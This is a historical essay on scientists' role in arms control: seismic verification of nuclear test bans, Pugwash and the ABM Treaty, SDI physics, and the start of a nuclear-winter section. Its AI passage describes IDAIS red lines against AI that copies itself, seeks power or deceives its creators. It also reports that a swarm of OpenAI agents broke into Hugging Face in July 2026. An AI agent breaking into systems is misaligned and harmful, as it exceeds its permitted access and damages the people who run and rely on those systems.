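In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, the CIA scientist Scoville describes Soviet delegates repeatedly conceding points at the conference. They accepted sampling flights over national territory after weeks of delay, apparently while they waited for instructions, and accepted the Western figure for the number of posts just before the end. They had also pressed for a network that could detect one-kiloton shots, which a government planning to cheat would hardly want. Scoville concluded that the Soviet Union did not intend to test secretly.

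His account also suggests that Moscow's wish for a treaty did much to bring about the agreement. Evidence persuaded the Soviet scientists on some points, such as how far sound carries, but only their government could have conceded overflights and foreign posts. Eisenhower called the report "a most important conclusion" and offered to negotiate. By early November all three nuclear powers had stopped testing.

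The experts did not discuss deliberate evasion or settle who would order an inspection. The West wanted every suspicious event to be open to inspection, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

### New data and the big hole

The agreement lasted less than five months. In October 1958 the United States carried out another series of tests, Hardtack II, several of them underground. In January 1959 American negotiators told the Soviets that the new data suggested earthquakes as strong as a given explosion were ten to fifteen times more common than the experts had assumed. The Geneva network would therefore reliably identify only events of about 20 kilotons or more. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet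 Union and China.

Romney's estimate was far too high. Richards and Zavales write that by the early 1970s seismologists put the number for the Soviet Union and China at about zero. Romney had overestimated how many earthquakes occur, underestimated what the network could detect, and used a formula that made explosions look fainter than they are.

The physicist Albert Latter and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force, raised a second problem, following a suggestion from Teller. They calculated that firing a bomb in an underground cavity large enough for the blast to press on the walls without crushing them would weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. With the largest reduction, this effect, called decoupling, might make a 300-kiloton bomb look like a one-kiloton bomb. A government panel under Lloyd Berkner thought the reduction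 would be closer to tenfold, and recommended better instruments and much more money for seismology. Latter opposed a test ban, but his theory was sound, and Hans Bethe, one of the ban's most prominent supporters, helped present it to the Soviets.

### Scientists divided by nationality

The presentation took place in Technical Working Group 2, which met in November and December 1959 to review the new data. Many of the scientists had agreed the year before, but this time they agreed on very little. Barth shows from the verbatim records that every participant sided with his own country.

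The Americans and Soviets argued first about the instrument. The Americans had used the Benioff seismograph, and the Soviets rejected its readings because it did not exactly match the 1958 specification. Fisk replied that no existing instrument did. The two sides then argued about which readings to count. Layers deep in the earth weaken seismic waves that arrive between about 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres from their source, and the Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko wanted to leave out stations in this "shadow zone". Leaving them out raised the average measured strength of the explosions, which made them look easier to detect. The American statistician John Tukey told him that other statisticians would look at anyone who did this "in a very peculiar way".

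From these choices came two rival formulas for the seismic magnitude M of an explosion with a yield of Y kilotons:

- American: M = 3.65 + log10 Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log10 Y

The American and Soviet estimates of seismic magnitude differ by only about 0.1 for a 20-kiloton explosion but by more than half a unit for a one-kiloton explosion, so the dispute was largely about small explosions, where the data were poorest. The Americans counted 25,000 earthquakes a year larger than a one-kiloton explosion, and the Soviets counted 3,000.

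Neither formula was right. Later measurements put the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion in Nevada at 3.92, almost exactly halfway between the values the two formulas gave. At the main Soviet test site the magnitude was 4.45, higher than even the Soviet delegation had claimed.

Barth finds no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved what they said, though the political scientist Robert Gilpin accused them in 1962 of specious arguments. Barth also finds no instruction telling the Americans to stress disagreement. But the governments had given their scientists different jobs. The Americans were told to update the estimates in light of the new data, while Fedorov's task was to protect the 1958 report, because a treaty could rest on it. The data came from so few explosions that honest scientists could do either. Haas expects experts who share standards of proof to draw their governments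 together, but in 1959 the scientists disagreed about the standards themselves, such as when to discard a reading.

### What muffling does to the numbers

A worked example shows why decoupling alarmed supporters of a ban. Seismic magnitude is a logarithmic scale on which each whole unit means waves ten times as high. Seismologists fit a separate line between magnitude and yield for each test site, as the National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) explains, because some rock carries waves better than others. For Balapan, part of the Soviet site in Kazakhstan where the rock is hard and stable, Richards and Zavales give:

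magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log10(yield in kilotons)

A five-kiloton explosion in solid rock therefore has a magnitude of about 4.97. If a cavity makes the same bomb look 70 times smaller, like an explosion of 0.071 kilotons, the magnitude falls by 0.75 × log10(70), or 1.38, to 3.59. Earthquakes become about ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so a monitor looking for the muffled explosion has to sort through 10 to the power 1.38, or about 24, times as many earthquakes.

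Latter's 300-fold figure, however, referred to the height of the waves and not to the apparent yield. If the cavity makes the waves 70 times lower, the result is worse for the monitor:

| How the five-kiloton bomb is fired | Magnitude | Natural events of at least that size (solid rock = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| In solid rock | 4.97 | 1 |
| In a cavity that cuts apparent yield 70-fold | 3.59 | 24 |
| In a cavity that cuts wave height 70-fold | 3.13 | 70 |

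A government could try to hide a nuclear test by decoupling, which means exploding the device in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic signal, but it would first have to dig the cavity. American engineers budgeted $3.2 million for a cavity to hold a shot of just 100 tons, and by 1965 they had spent more than that without starting to dig. In 1966 they fired a small nuclear device in a cavity that an earlier explosion had made in salt, and measured a roughly 70-fold reduction in the seismic signal. Decoupling therefore works, but to hide a militarily useful test a government would have to excavate an enormous space and get rid of the rock or brine without anyone noticing.

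### How many inspections?

Seismographs would leave some events unexplained, so the negotiators discussed how many of those events foreign inspectors could visit. In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75 and to allow about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. The next month the Soviets accepted the magnitude limit on condition that all sides also temporarily stopped smaller tests, but they later offered only three inspections. American experts thought that magnitude 4.75 corresponded to a yield of about 20 kilotons. Later formulas put the yield at about 10 kilotons in Nevada and 2.5 in Kazakhstan, so the limit would have restricted Soviet tests much more than American ones.

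The United States and the Soviet Union moved closer on the number of inspections but never agreed. By early 1963 President Kennedy was asking for eight to ten and Khrushchev was offering two or three. Neither figure followed from seismology. American data in 1962 suggested that only 10 to 15 events of magnitude 4.75 or more would go unidentified in the Soviet Union each year, but a government couldn't work out from that how many it needed to visit to deter cheating. Inspections might also have found little, because a team would have had to search a wide area for signs of digging and then drill hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample. Swedish scientists doubted that inspectors would often succeed, and *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) reports that American scientists increasingly agreed.

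The Soviets feared that inspectors would spy, which was hard to dismiss after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960. Many Americans thought a government that refused inspection must have something to hide. Their distrust grew in September 1961, when the Soviet Union broke the three-year pause with a huge series of tests it had clearly been preparing for some time.

In April 1962, eight countries outside both alliances tried to get around the deadlock with a memorandum proposing an international commission of scientists and a monitoring system on a "purely scientific and nonpolitical basis". Jacobson and Stein explain that an earlier draft had clearly obliged states to accept inspections, but India's ambassador, Arthur Lall, had insisted on making this ambiguous. The Soviet Union accepted the memorandum as a basis for talks, while the United States promised only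 to consider it seriously, because it seemed to leave inspections voluntary. The memorandum still became the focus of the talks, and each side interpreted it as supporting its own position. The commission would have produced agreed findings about suspicious events, but it could not have forced a government to open its territory.

### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made Kennedy and Khrushchev keener on an agreement, and heavy testing that year had raised radioactivity around the world. People most feared tests in the air, in space and under water, and each side thought it could detect these from outside the other's territory. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev offered to ban only those tests, and for the first time did not insist on a pause in underground testing as well. Kennedy's envoy, Averell Harriman, still tried for a complete ban when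 talks opened in Moscow on 15 July. The Soviets said that none of their seismologists was available to meet the one in his delegation. By 25 July the negotiators had a text, which included no international monitoring or inspections.

American politics also worked against a complete ban. Kennedy wanted more than the two-thirds of the Senate that a treaty requires, and a complete ban did not have that support. In March Romney told Congress that the planned network could detect most tests down to one kiloton in granite, but that decoupling could weaken a signal 200-fold. The Senate approved the Limited Test Ban Treaty in September by 80 votes to 19, after the military chiefs had obtained a promise of an extensive underground test programme. The Nobel committee announced Pauling's peace prize on the day the treaty took effect.

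Fallout dropped sharply, but over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 tests underground, about one a week.

Richards and Zavales argue that the scientific objection to a full ban was mistaken. First movements proved a poor way to tell explosions from earthquakes, because background noise often hides them. But in the early 1960s seismologists found that earthquakes produce much stronger surface waves than explosions of similar size, and by the late 1960s this method worked well enough to monitor the kind of ban that negotiators had discussed. They estimate that the network proposed in 1958 would have been about ten times as sensitive as the US government then required.

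Better seismology alone would probably not have produced a complete test ban in 1963. It would have removed the opponents' most respectable argument, and perhaps enough senators would then have supported a ban. But the Defense Department and the weapons laboratories wanted to continue testing however well tests could be detected. A Pentagon panel had objected in 1962 that even tests too small to detect would teach the Soviets most of the important principles of weapon design. No seismic network could have met that objection, because some explosions would always be too small for it to detect.

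### An argument over Soviet cheating

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. This created a diplomatic problem because a test of a given yield produced a larger seismic magnitude at Balapan, in Kazakhstan, than in Nevada. By the formula for Balapan, a 150-kiloton test has a magnitude of about 6.1. Under the formula for Nevada, that magnitude would imply a yield of about 470 kilotons, a serious violation. American analysts corrected for part of the difference but disagreed about how much to correct, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration charged that the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit.

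Van Der Vink and Paine (1993) say in *The politics of verification* that new talks on verifying the limit changed American attitudes to Soviet compliance, but also showed how people can misuse technical arguments to promote a political agenda. Private American scientists set up seismometers in Kazakhstan in 1986, and the two governments later measured explosions together at each other's sites. Once both sides had calibrated their formulas against known explosions, they had little left to dispute.

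### Rehearsing a treaty before anyone had agreed to it

Technical cooperation went better in a group with a more modest task. In 1976, on a Swedish proposal, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to design an international exchange of seismic data. The group was not allowed to judge whether such a system would be adequate to verify a test ban. Although a narrow mandate can be used to sideline advice, this one kept the group away from the political question that had divided scientists in 1959, and the group kept working through the worst years of East-West relations in the 1980s.

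The group tested its ideas in three trials. In 1984 dozens of countries exchanged basic measurements, such as the arrival times of waves, and in 1991 they exchanged full recordings. The third trial began in January 1995 with a network about the size of the one that the treaty would later use. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) reports that the trial's data centre listed about 100,000 seismic events in five years. The end of the Cold War had made governments willing to negotiate a complete ban. When they began in 1994, the group's work meant that they did not have to start by debating seismic instruments and could judge a working system instead of a theoretical one.

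The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size. India blocked it at the Geneva conference, where decisions require consensus, so the treaty's supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996. The treaty's International Monitoring System has 50 main seismic stations and 120 auxiliary ones, along with 80 stations for radioactive particles and gases, 60 for low-frequency sound in the air and 11 for sound in the sea.

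The treaty also settles two arguments that the experts of 1958 could not resolve. The organisation that runs the network supplies data and helps with analysis, but each government decides whether an event was a nuclear explosion. A state that wants an on-site inspection needs the votes of 30 of the 51 members of an executive council, so inspection is neither automatic nor subject to one country's veto.

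### North Korea and the US Senate

The monitoring network detected seismic waves from all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which had a yield below one kiloton. Radioactive gas was a less reliable sign of a test. A station in Canada picked up traces after the 2006 test, and one in Japan did so about 55 days after the February 2013 test, but no station found any after the 2009 test.

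The failure to detect radioactive gas from North Korea's 2009 test gave both supporters and opponents of the test-ban treaty in Washington an argument. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's 2009 Nuclear Test* notes that opponents might accept only radioactive material as proof of a nuclear explosion. Inspectors could have looked for it at the site, but no state can demand an inspection until the treaty is in force, and North Korea could help keep it from entering into force by not ratifying it.

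The United States signed the treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999, with 48 votes for and 51 against. Approval required 67. Opponents argued that a country could cheat by hiding small tests and that American weapons might become unreliable without testing. General John Shalikashvili, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, then commissioned the National Academy of Sciences to examine the technical points raised in the debate.

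Its 2002 review found that the completed network would detect and identify explosions of one kiloton or more anywhere, if no one tried to hide them, and could detect some underground explosions as small as 10 to 100 tons. The reviewers thought there were only two plausible ways to hide a test, decoupling it or concealing it among the blasts at a large mine, and considered both difficult.

The follow-up review, the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), reported that the number of certified stations had grown from 3 in 2000 to 264 in early 2011. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), the review concluded overall that the United States had no technical reason to resume testing. The Senate has not voted on the treaty again. The reviews answered the questions senators had raised, but they could not establish how small a hidden test would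 have to be to be harmless, or whether a future president might want to test a new design.

### The treaty in 2026

The treaty is still not in force, because 44 named countries must all ratify it first. Eight of them, including the United States, China, India and North Korea, had never done so by November 2023, when Russia withdrew its own ratification. In October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would begin testing its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, though his energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

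The argument of 1959 returned in February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, told the Geneva conference that China had carried out a small nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide such tests. China denied it. The treaty organisation replied that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear explosion on that date. That month, Princeton University (2026) advertised a talk by Paul Richards on what happens when policy makers are hostile to a conclusion the technical community strongly holds.

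Seismology cannot quite settle this accusation. If Chinese rock behaves like the rock at Balapan, a half-kiloton explosion muffled 70-fold would have a magnitude of about 2.4 to 2.8. Richards and Zavales put the main network's detection threshold in Eurasia at about 3.25, so the lack of a detection is good evidence against an ordinary test of that size but little evidence against a well-muffled one. Inspectors might be able to find out, but no government can require China to admit them while the treaty is not in force.

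## Did unofficial meetings of scientists change policy on missile defence?

The scientists who argued about seismographs at Geneva in 1959 were official delegates, and each sided with his own country. In the same years, other American and Soviet scientists were meeting privately at conferences that no government had convened. Supporters of such track-two meetings often credit them with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the two countries gave up nearly all defences against each other's long-range missiles. The treaty is a useful test of this claim because the Soviet government had to reverse its position before signing.

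### The manifesto and the conferences

On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) in London. Albert Einstein had signed it days before he died, and nine other scientists signed it too. The signatories warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, though they admitted that nobody could be certain. They doubted that a ban on the bombs would survive the outbreak of war, since each side would start building them again at once. They still wanted a ban as a first step, because it would reduce the fear of surprise attack. They also claimed that experts' views of the danger depended on how much each expert knew and not on politics, which the Geneva talks soon made harder to believe.

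The manifesto called on scientists to meet, but finding the money took two years. According to Open Philanthropy, an appeal to wealthy people brought in small gifts and refusals until the shipowner Aristotle Onassis and the industrialist Cyrus Eaton each offered to pay if he could choose the place. The scientists accepted Eaton's offer and met in July 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, which gave the conferences their name. According to *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020), 22 scientists attended, four of them from the Soviet Union.

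Eaton's support soon became awkward because he openly campaigned for friendship with the Soviet Union. Sachse (2020), in *Patronage Impossible*, describes a 1960 public letter in which three scientists said he had paid for three conferences in Canada and a large part of one in Austria. By then, the leaders of Pugwash were trying to separate the conferences from him.

People could attend Pugwash meetings only by invitation, usually because somebody already involved had recommended them. The organisers looked for Western scientists from both left and right, including some with links to government, and hoped that participants would quietly pass on ideas to officials they knew. According to a review published by ISSF, Pugwash's harshest Western critics called it a Communist front, while Soviet hawks thought it served Western imperialism.

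### Why a defence might make things worse

By the early 1960s both superpowers were working on interceptors, rockets meant to destroy incoming warheads. Many American physicists came to believe that such defences would be futile and counterproductive, according to *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* in Physics Today.

They thought defences futile because an attacker could defeat them cheaply. Above the atmosphere there is no air to slow a light object, so a balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead and a radar may be unable to tell them apart. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a country has 300 interceptors, each with an 80% chance of destroying its target, and spreads them evenly over whatever arrives:

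| What arrives | Warheads stopped | Warheads that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 warheads | 240 | 760 |
| 100 warheads | about 99 | about 1 |
| 100 warheads among 900 decoys | 24 | 76 |

This defence is of little use against a full attack. But if its owner struck first and destroyed 900 of the other side's 1,000 warheads, it would stop nearly all of the retaliation. In a crisis, both governments would therefore have a reason to fire early. A rival that saw the interceptors being built would also add warheads or decoys to be sure of getting through, and probably more than it needed, since it would have to assume that the interceptors worked well.

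To let through fewer than 1% of the warheads, the defender in the example needs three interceptors for every object that might be a warhead. It can keep up with the attacker only if three interceptors cost less than one more warhead or decoy balloon.

The argument is much weaker when the threat is an accidental launch, or an attack by a small country that cannot make good decoys. It also sounded perverse to anyone who thought a government's first duty was to protect its people.

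### How the argument reached Moscow

Soviet leaders favoured missile defence and were building a system around Moscow. In 1964 American scientists explained the case against such systems to Soviet colleagues and proposed a treaty to limit them. In *Arms Control Physics*, the physicist Frank von Hippel names Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion programme, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, as senior scientists who later helped to persuade their government.

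The discussions also continued in a smaller joint study group. *Communicators in the Cold War*, a 1996 study by Bernd Kubbig, identifies the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty as the group's leading American from 1962 to 1975. The Americans also had good contacts. Around 1960, Doty attended a Harvard–MIT seminar whose members included Jerome Wiesner, who became President Kennedy's science adviser, and Henry Kissinger, who later negotiated for President Nixon (Evangelista, *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, 2023).

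In June 1967 the American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, also made the case against missile defence to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who replied indignantly that defence was moral. Three years of talks among scientists had evidently not yet convinced the Soviet leadership. By 1971, however, Soviet negotiators wanted a treaty on missile defences alone, while the Americans insisted on limits for offensive missiles as well.

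The ABM Treaty, signed in May 1972, banned defences based in space and allowed each country two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors each. The two governments cut this to one site each in 1974.

### Who changed the Soviet position?

Adler and the political scientist Matthew Evangelista both give scientists much of the credit. Adler points out that leaders had no nuclear war to learn from, so their expectations came from theories and models developed by a network of American experts. He called Pugwash a "switchboard" for making and maintaining connections. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), which concentrates on the Soviet side, Evangelista argues that Soviet scientists had privileged access to their leaders because the leaders respected them, while American scientists had to compete with other groups for attention. A closed political system might therefore be easier to influence, at least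 for insiders.

One of Evangelista's documents is a draft report that Millionshchikov wrote for the Academy in September 1972. In it, he credits Pugwash proposals with contributing to six agreements, including the ABM Treaty, the Limited Test Ban Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. The report is useful because a participant wrote it at the time. But he was describing his organisation's achievements to his superiors, and the length of the list suggests he may have exaggerated them.

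Western critics worried instead that Soviet delegates, who could travel only with permission, would repeat the official line. But if Moscow trusted scientists enough to let them travel, it might also listen to them afterwards. The harder problem for historians is that the government may have used its scientists to try out a change it was already considering.

There were many other reasons for a treaty. Evangelista himself mentions the cost of the arms race and the rough parity between the two arsenals. The Soviet missile force was catching up with the American one in the late 1960s, and the defence around Moscow was expensive and disappointing. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that Nixon's government pursued disarmament, stability and American advantage at the same time. Nixon's missile defence had survived in the Senate by a single vote in 1969, so he was trading away something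 Congress might have refused him anyway. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, also doubts that the search for stability fully explains the talks. He thinks both superpowers wanted to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics.

Soviet military power and Soviet opinion changed in the same years, so it is hard to tell how much of the shift in policy came from persuasion and how much from bargaining. Cost and nuclear parity with the United States explain fairly well why Moscow wanted some agreement, but less well why it wanted such tight limits on defences that its premier had recently called moral. Fear of better American technology could explain the tight limits.

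Rani reaches a similarly mixed conclusion in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study of track-two diplomacy. Rani thinks that the discussions probably mattered to the Soviet decision to propose strict limits, but that the treaty could have happened without them. Respected scientists gave leaders another reason for a policy that other considerations already favoured. That seems about right, and it is a smaller claim than Millionshchikov's.

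### The Strategic Defense Initiative

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan announced a research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, that he hoped would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". A few aides had prepared the announcement in secret. Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, learned of it only days beforehand, and no outside panel reviewed the idea first. The programme's most ambitious designs used lasers or particle beams to destroy missiles in their first few minutes of flight, before they could release any warheads or decoys. This would have solved the decoy problem if anyone could have built the beam weapons.

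Soviet experts had already reviewed domestic proposals similar to Reagan's missile defence programme and found them vulnerable. In *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*, von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) describe what followed as participants, so they have an interest in the story. The physicist Evgeny Velikhov organised a committee of Soviet scientists. In its studies, the committee advised against copying the American programme and recommended much cheaper countermeasures. It also wrote to American scientists to ask whether they had changed their minds about missile defence. Von Hippel and the mathematician Jeremy Stone replied for the Federation of American Scientists that they had not, and that they wanted the ABM Treaty strengthened.

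The outside review came four years after the speech. In April 1987 the American Physical Society, the physicists' professional body, published *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons*, by a group with access to secret data under Nicolaas Bloembergen and Kumar Patel. The group compared what each device had achieved with what missile defence would require:

- Chemical lasers using hydrogen or deuterium fluoride needed at least 100 times more power.
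- Neutral particle beams needed accelerators with 100 times the voltage and 100 times the duty cycle, which is the share of time the beam is on.
- Excimer lasers, which fire pulses of ultraviolet light, needed at least 10,000 times more energy.
- Atomic iodine lasers needed at least 100,000 times more power.

For some other devices, including X-ray lasers powered by nuclear explosions, physicists had yet to show that the basic ideas worked. The group thought it would take at least ten years of intensive research just to learn enough to judge whether beam weapons could be effective.

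A rough calculation shows why a factor of 100 matters so much. Diffraction spreads even a perfect laser beam, and with a wavelength of 2.7 micrometres and a mirror ten metres wide, the spot 2,000 kilometres away has a radius of about 0.66 metres:

radius = 1.22 × wavelength × distance ÷ mirror width

That spot covers about 13,600 square centimetres. If burning through a hardened missile takes 10 kilojoules per square centimetre, the laser must deliver about 136 million joules. A 200-kilowatt beam would need more than 11 minutes, but the missile's engines burn for perhaps three to five minutes. A beam 100 times stronger would need about seven seconds, and would then have to turn to the next of several hundred missiles.

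The study's effect on policy was probably modest. The programme's managers called it too pessimistic and had begun to plan a first system that used interceptor rockets rather than beams. Both before and after the study appeared, Congress gave Reagan less money than he requested. Still, opponents could now quote figures from physicists who had seen the secret data.

It came too late to influence the most important Soviet decision, which was to stop making missile cuts conditional on Reagan keeping his programme within the ABM Treaty. Stone had argued in Moscow in April 1985 that cuts should come first, because Americans would lose interest in missile defence once both sides were disarming. In early 1987 Andrei Sakharov, newly back from internal exile, made a related argument in public. He said the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, should go ahead with reductions because the American programme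 would never have much military value. Physics Today reports that the Soviet leadership endorsed that view two weeks later. The timing suggests that Sakharov may have had some influence, but Gorbachev had also been hearing from Velikhov's committee for two years and needed to save money.

### Seismometers near Semipalatinsk

Velikhov had meanwhile helped to arrange a joint project between American and Soviet scientists. Gorbachev had stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, but Reagan declined to join him. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Thomas Cochran, an American physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, proposed that scientists from both countries run seismic stations around each other's test sites. Velikhov got government approval over a weekend and signed the agreement for the Soviet Academy.

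American seismologists reached Kazakhstan on 9 July and began to set up three stations around the Semipalatinsk test site. They placed permanent instruments in boreholes 100 metres deep, away from surface noise, to record higher frequencies than earthquake studies normally used. A Norwegian array had shown the advantage of higher frequencies in 1979, when they clearly distinguished a half-kiloton Soviet test from a simultaneous earthquake. Soviet seismologists went to Nevada two years after the Americans arrived in Kazakhstan.

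For decades American officials had treated Soviet resistance to inspectors as a fixed obstacle to a test ban. The project showed that a Soviet leader who wanted an agreement could remove that obstacle in a few days. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviets did the same, and von Hippel and colleagues say Soviet openness had a dramatic impact there. The Senate took six more years to agree. The stations were also an easy case, because they opened during a pause in testing and a friendly government had chosen the visitors, whereas a government that suspects cheating needs to send inspectors where they are unwelcome.

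Visits helped with missile defence as well. In 1987 Velikhov took members of Congress to a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk. The US government had correctly complained that its location broke the ABM Treaty, and the Soviets later admitted this and began tearing it down. But the visitors could see that the radar was unprotected against nearby nuclear explosions and used too long a wavelength to direct interceptors in battle. Two years later another delegation visited a site that the Pentagon had described as part of a secret Soviet version of Reagan's programme, and found only low-powered lasers.

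### Chinese and Western scientists on AI

The nearest present counterpart to Pugwash is the *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, or IDAIS, which brings together Chinese and Western scientists. Its signatories include Andrew Yao, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, both winners of the Turing Award in computer science. By March 2026 IDAIS listed four meetings, each of which had issued a public statement:

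- Oxford, 2023: a call for global action on AI safety
- Beijing, 2024: "red lines" against building systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators
- Venice, September 2024: a description of AI safety as a global public good, with proposals for governments
- Shanghai, July 2025: a warning about misalignment, in which AI systems pursue aims that their makers did not intend

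IDAIS's Venice statement, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), is the most useful to a negotiator. It asks states to prepare for emergencies and to fund independent research on verification. The version published in Noema, *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, would require developers to show their own authorities that their systems will not cross the red lines. Experts and safety authorities would set up a way to report incidents.

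Two years later officials proposed something similar. On 20 September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced an official dialogue with China and said that Washington had suggested a system of alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The resemblance is weak evidence that the earlier proposal influenced officials. Washington and Moscow had set up a crisis hotline in 1963, and in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, which gave officials their own reason to consider alerts.

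Chinese officials have used some of the scientists' language too. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman on the need to keep AI from "getting out of control", but he was answering a question about recent remarks in the American industry. The analyst Kyle Chan, in *China is scared of AI*, sees only limited signs that Beijing takes large-scale dangers more seriously. He thinks Chinese policymakers worry mainly about political and social risks and believe that runaway self-improvement is still a long way off. Any influence the dialogues have had on these views is not yet visible in the policymakers' priorities.

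Evangelista gives reasons to expect less from meetings between Chinese and American scientists than from Pugwash. Private contacts between Americans and Soviets were valuable because they were rare, whereas Chinese and American scientists meet often. China's economy is also growing relative to the American one, while the Soviet economy declined relative to it from the 1970s, so the cost of an arms race may worry China's leaders less. He leaves open whether Chinese scientists have the access to their leaders that Artsimovich had to his.

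### What evidence would show an effect?

Rani divides the case for track-two influence into separate claims, and a historian would need evidence for each link between the meeting and the policy:

- notes or letters showing what participants believed before the meeting and what they believed afterwards
- a reason to think they would not have picked up the same idea from journals, the press or official talks
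- a record of a participant taking the idea to a named official
- government papers in which officials use that idea to justify a decision, ideally with a detail that came from the meeting

For the ABM Treaty, historians have fairly good evidence that Soviet scientists changed their minds and spoke to their government. The evidence that this advice changed Soviet policy is weakest, and Rani rates it as only weakly positive. For IDAIS, the public statements show what the scientists agreed on, but nobody has published a record connecting them to a government decision. An unpublished record may exist, since the participants would have good reason to keep it private for now.

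Historians study Pugwash partly because a treaty followed, and one of Rani's readers warned against choosing a case because of its outcome. A fairer test would be to list all the long-running dialogues between rival states, including those that no treaty followed, and count how often policy changed.

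## What did the forecast of nuclear winter do to arms control?

In 1983 a group of American scientists forecast that smoke from a nuclear war could darken the sky and ruin harvests across the northern hemisphere, including in countries that no bomb had hit. They called the effect nuclear winter. If they were right, a government that carried out a perfectly successful first strike might still starve its own people. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev both spoke of the forecast, but it is unclear whether it contributed to the treaty they signed in 1987, the first to abolish a whole class of nuclear missiles.

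### From burning cities to failed harvests

The idea of nuclear winter came from a 1982 paper on smoke by the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks. According to *O que é inverno nuclear?*, an article in the Brazilian magazine *Superinteressante*, they estimated that burning a million square kilometres of forest would produce 200 to 400 million tonnes of smoke. Spread over the northern hemisphere, that smoke would block 50% to 99% of the sunlight at noon.

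Later work concentrated on cities, where burning oil, plastic and asphalt make blacker smoke than wood does. The forecast has five steps:

1. Nuclear explosions set cities on fire. This happened at both Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but only Hiroshima had a true firestorm, a single huge fire that draws in air from all sides. Nobody knows how completely a modern concrete city would burn.
2. The fires produce soot. The amount depends on how much fuel a city contains and how it burns, and researchers have to assume both.
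3. The soot rises above the weather. Rain washes out low-lying soot within days or weeks, but soot in the stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up, can stay for years. Sunlight heats it there, and the warmed air carries it higher. Satellites saw this happen after forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20. Scientists disagree about how much smoke from a burning city would get high enough for it to start.
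4. The soot blocks sunlight and the ground cools. This step is well supported, partly because large volcanic eruptions also cool the earth, though with different particles.
5. Harvests fail. Crops certainly suffer from cold and darkness, but the number of people who starve also depends on food stocks, trade and what farmers do next.

The uncertainty in the first three steps is worse than it looks because the quantities multiply:

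soot in the stratosphere = area burned × fuel per square metre × share of fuel burned × soot per kilogram burned × share that rises high enough

If each of these five numbers could be double or half the best estimate, the answer could be too high or too low by a factor of 32.

### The 1983 study

Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published *Nuclear Winter* in the journal Science in December 1983. People soon called the study TTAPS, after the authors' initials. The five scientists had earlier studied volcanic dust and dust storms on Mars. For this study, they linked three models. One estimated the smoke and dust a given war would produce, another followed the particles as they clumped together and fell, and the third calculated sunlight and temperature.

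The study's main scenario was a war of 5,000 megatons (a megaton is the force of a million tons of TNT), with 10,400 explosions and a fifth of the explosive power aimed at cities and industry. In this scenario, average land temperatures fell from 13°C to about −23°C within a few weeks and took months to recover. An attack of 100 megatons, with a thousand bombs dropped on city centres, was almost as bad despite using only 2% of the explosive power, because it burned the places with the most fuel.

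The temperature model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air above dry land. It had no winds, seasons or coastlines, and no oceans to release stored heat. The paper acknowledged these omissions and estimated that the real cooling might be 30% smaller than the model predicted in the middle of continents and 70% smaller near coasts.

### Sagan's threshold

Sagan, already famous as a television astronomer, publicized the findings before the paper appeared. In late October 1983 he described them in Parade, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers across the United States. A public conference in Washington followed, with a satellite link to scientists in Moscow. Critics complained that he was campaigning on unpublished work, although about a hundred scientists had examined it at a private meeting in April.

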